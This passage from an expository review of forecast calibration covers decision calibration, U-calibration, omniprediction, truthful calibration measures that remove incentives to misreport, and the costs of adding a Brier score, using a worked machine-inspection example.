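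Finding the worst group can be slow. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, and Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. They stress that the guarantee applies to averages over a population, so a hospital can't promise any individual patient a low expected loss.

### U-calibration

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) aim to protect users whom the forecaster knows nothing about. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's total penalty minus the total penalty for always forecasting the event's overall frequency, under whichever bounded proper score makes this difference largest. If the error is small, no user with bounded stakes can do much worse by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the overall frequency.

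A good Brier score doesn't ensure that every user does at least as well by trusting the forecasts as by always taking the same action. In one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always reports 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. Suppose a user loses 100 if the event happens without protection, and protection costs 10, so the user protects when the forecast is above 0.1. Trusting the forecasts costs this user 15 on average, while protecting every time costs 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper score avoids this problem.

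This is consistent with the regret bound. If the forecaster believed 0.2 and 0.8 but reported 0 and 1, the excess Brier penalty would be 0.04, and the bound would allow an average regret of up to 20.

An evaluator doesn't have to try every possible score, because the worst single-threshold score always reveals at least half of the U-calibration error.

Kleinberg and colleagues also give a forecasting algorithm whose total error over T forecasts grows no faster than √T, even for the worst possible sequence of outcomes. No algorithm can guarantee that rate for ordinary calibration error. For events with more than two outcomes, they prove a somewhat weaker guarantee.

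U-calibration's weakness is that its benchmark is easy to meet. A model that reports 0.08 every night has no U-calibration error, because 0.08 is the overall frequency, even though its reports don't distinguish risky nights from safe ones.

### Omniprediction

A stronger benchmark compares the forecasts with rules based on other information. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines an omnipredictor for a class of loss functions and a class of simple rules. For every loss function in the class, a user can turn the omnipredictor's forecasts into actions that do almost as well as the best of those rules, without looking at the data again.

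Suppose the machine's 15% nights are the hot ones. A user who buys the remote check only on hot nights pays an average of 3, while a user who relies on a constant report of 0.08 pays 5. The constant report therefore isn't an omnipredictor if the class of rules includes "act on hot nights".

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as hot nights or older machines. Their theorem covers convex loss functions that don't change too abruptly, including any fixed penalties for false alarms and misses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses and needs only overall calibration plus multiaccuracy, meaning that forecasts are right on average in each group. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the idea to users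 who care about their losses within particular groups.

A simpler result applies when nobody has any information beyond the forecasts. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955, relabels a model's forecasts while keeping them in the same order. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that after this relabelling, no user with a proper loss can gain much from any other relabelling that keeps the order. The algorithm takes little computation and protects against shading, but it can't separate nights that the model gave the same forecast.

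Even a full omnipredictor may leave out information. If only a vibration sensor distinguishes the risky nights, and the class contains only rules about temperature, a constant report of 0.08 can still qualify. Adding rules about vibration to the class fixes this. However, one way to build an omnipredictor is through multiaccuracy, and *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out that even for very simple classes, a multiaccurate predictor must be complex enough to capture how each rule relates to the true risk.

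| Guarantee | Decisions covered | Trusting the forecasts does about as well as | Can a report of 0.08 every night pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | A list, or all with at most K actions | The decision rules of other users in the set | Yes |
| U-calibration | All with bounded stakes | The best constant forecast | Yes |
| Omniprediction | A class of loss functions | The best rule in a chosen class | Only if no rule in the class does better |

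### Do calibration measures reward honesty?

Training a model directly on one of these measures can backfire, because most calibration measures reward misreporting when the sample is finite.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example using expected calibration error, which groups identical reports and compares each group's report with its outcomes. Suppose the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster hardly ever repeats a number, so the measure compares each report with a single outcome of 0 or 1, giving an error of at least 1/3. If a forecaster always reports 0.5, the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hartline, Hu and Wu also prove that, under every previously known calibration measure, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error. For the machine, these measures favour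 reporting 0.08 every night.

Their own measure removes this incentive. It divides the reports into two bins at a random boundary, adds up the differences between reports and outcomes in each bin, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible boundaries. Random variation in the outcomes contributes the same amount however the reports fall into bins, so a forecaster can't reduce it by merging them. The rest of the measure depends only on the gap between reports and true probabilities, and is zero when the reports are honest.

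However, the incentive for honesty is very weak. Suppose each of 100 nights is equally likely to have a risk of 1% or 15%. Reporting 8% every night raises the expected error by only 0.000049, compared with 0.0049 under the average Brier score. This increase shrinks as the number of nights grows, so a small side reward could outweigh it.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend this work to events with many outcomes. They prove that under a truthful measure, a more informative calibrated model never has a larger expected error than a less informative one. In their tests on image classifiers, the ranking of models under a standard measure reversed when the number of bins changed from 2,000 to 5, while the ranking under a truthful measure stayed roughly the same.

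It is harder to keep a forecaster honest when it sees each outcome before making the next forecast. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that all existing calibration measures for this setting are far from truthful. For example, a forecaster might predict a series of fair coin flips and then a series of events that it knows won't happen. If too many of the flips came up heads, it can report 50% for some of the impossible events, so that the events it gave a 50% chance happen closer to half the time.

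Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure that distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can remove this incentive completely. But they nearly remove it by subtracting an allowance for chance variation and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. This is much like adding a little Brier score to the inspection penalty.

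U-calibration has the same problem. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) show that it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. They also prove that any measure that limits every user's regret and gives a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins must sometimes strongly reward dishonesty. This conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, and for that case they construct a measure that limits both every user's regret and the incentive to misreport.

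These measures are therefore more useful for auditing a model than for rewarding it. If developers train on one, adding a strictly proper score is a sensible precaution.

### What the protection costs

If a model is flexible enough to report its beliefs exactly, adding a Brier score doesn't make the current decision worse, because honest reports minimize both the decision-tailored penalty and the Brier penalty. With a simpler model, reducing one penalty may increase the other, but a small Brier weight may only break ties between reports that do equally well on the decision-tailored penalty.

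In the earlier temperature example, the risks were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.55, and the forecasts had to lie on a straight line. With a quarter of the Brier score added, the best line gives forecasts of 0, just under 0.2 and just under 0.4. These still lead to the right inspection decision every night, and the forecast for hot nights is closer to the truth than the 0.25 that the inspection score alone allowed. Adding the Brier score would cause needless inspections only if it were multiplied by about 400. Results can be worse on real data, and the mixed score that Wessel and colleagues used for wind speeds still made forecasts slightly less accurate overall.

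Missing outcomes are a more serious obstacle. When the operator inspects the machine, the bill is 20 whether or not it would have failed, so the inspection score can be computed without that outcome, but the Brier score can't. If the mechanic can't tell whether the machine would have failed, the operator can apply the Brier part only on nights when nobody inspects. It then doesn't penalize reports above 0.2, and a model that is 95% sure of a failure can still report 0.2.

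The operator could leave the machine alone on a few randomly chosen risky nights and increase the Brier penalty on those nights to make up for the risky nights with missing outcomes, as in the method for options that are not chosen. At a risk of 0.95, each such night costs an extra 75 on average, so doing this on one risky night in 100 costs an average of 0.75 per risky night. Where a failure could injure someone, leaving the machine alone may be unacceptable. Calibration tests have the same problem because they also need the missing outcomes.

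### When a tailored score is enough

A purely tailored score is still reasonable if the decision is fixed, nobody will reuse the report or the model, and a simple model or scarce data makes accuracy near the threshold especially valuable. The operator can make reuse of the report less likely by displaying and storing only "inspect" or "wait".

A tailored score can also be the best way to reward effort. Lovén and Tarkoma cite research by Li and coauthors on motivating a forecaster to gather information that takes effort to get. The best score in that research puts its weight on a single threshold, set at the forecaster's initial probability.

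For the machine, suppose a slow analysis can determine whether tonight's risk is 1% or 15%, and without it the model's estimate is 8%. If the largest possible penalty is 1, the analysis lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.0049. A score with all its weight at 0.08 lowers it by 0.038, nearly eight times as much. But that score distinguishes reports only by whether they are above or below 0.08, so once the analysis is done, the model can report 15% as 0.9 without increasing its expected penalty. An operator who wants the model to do the analysis and report an accurate number would have to put some weight on other thresholds.
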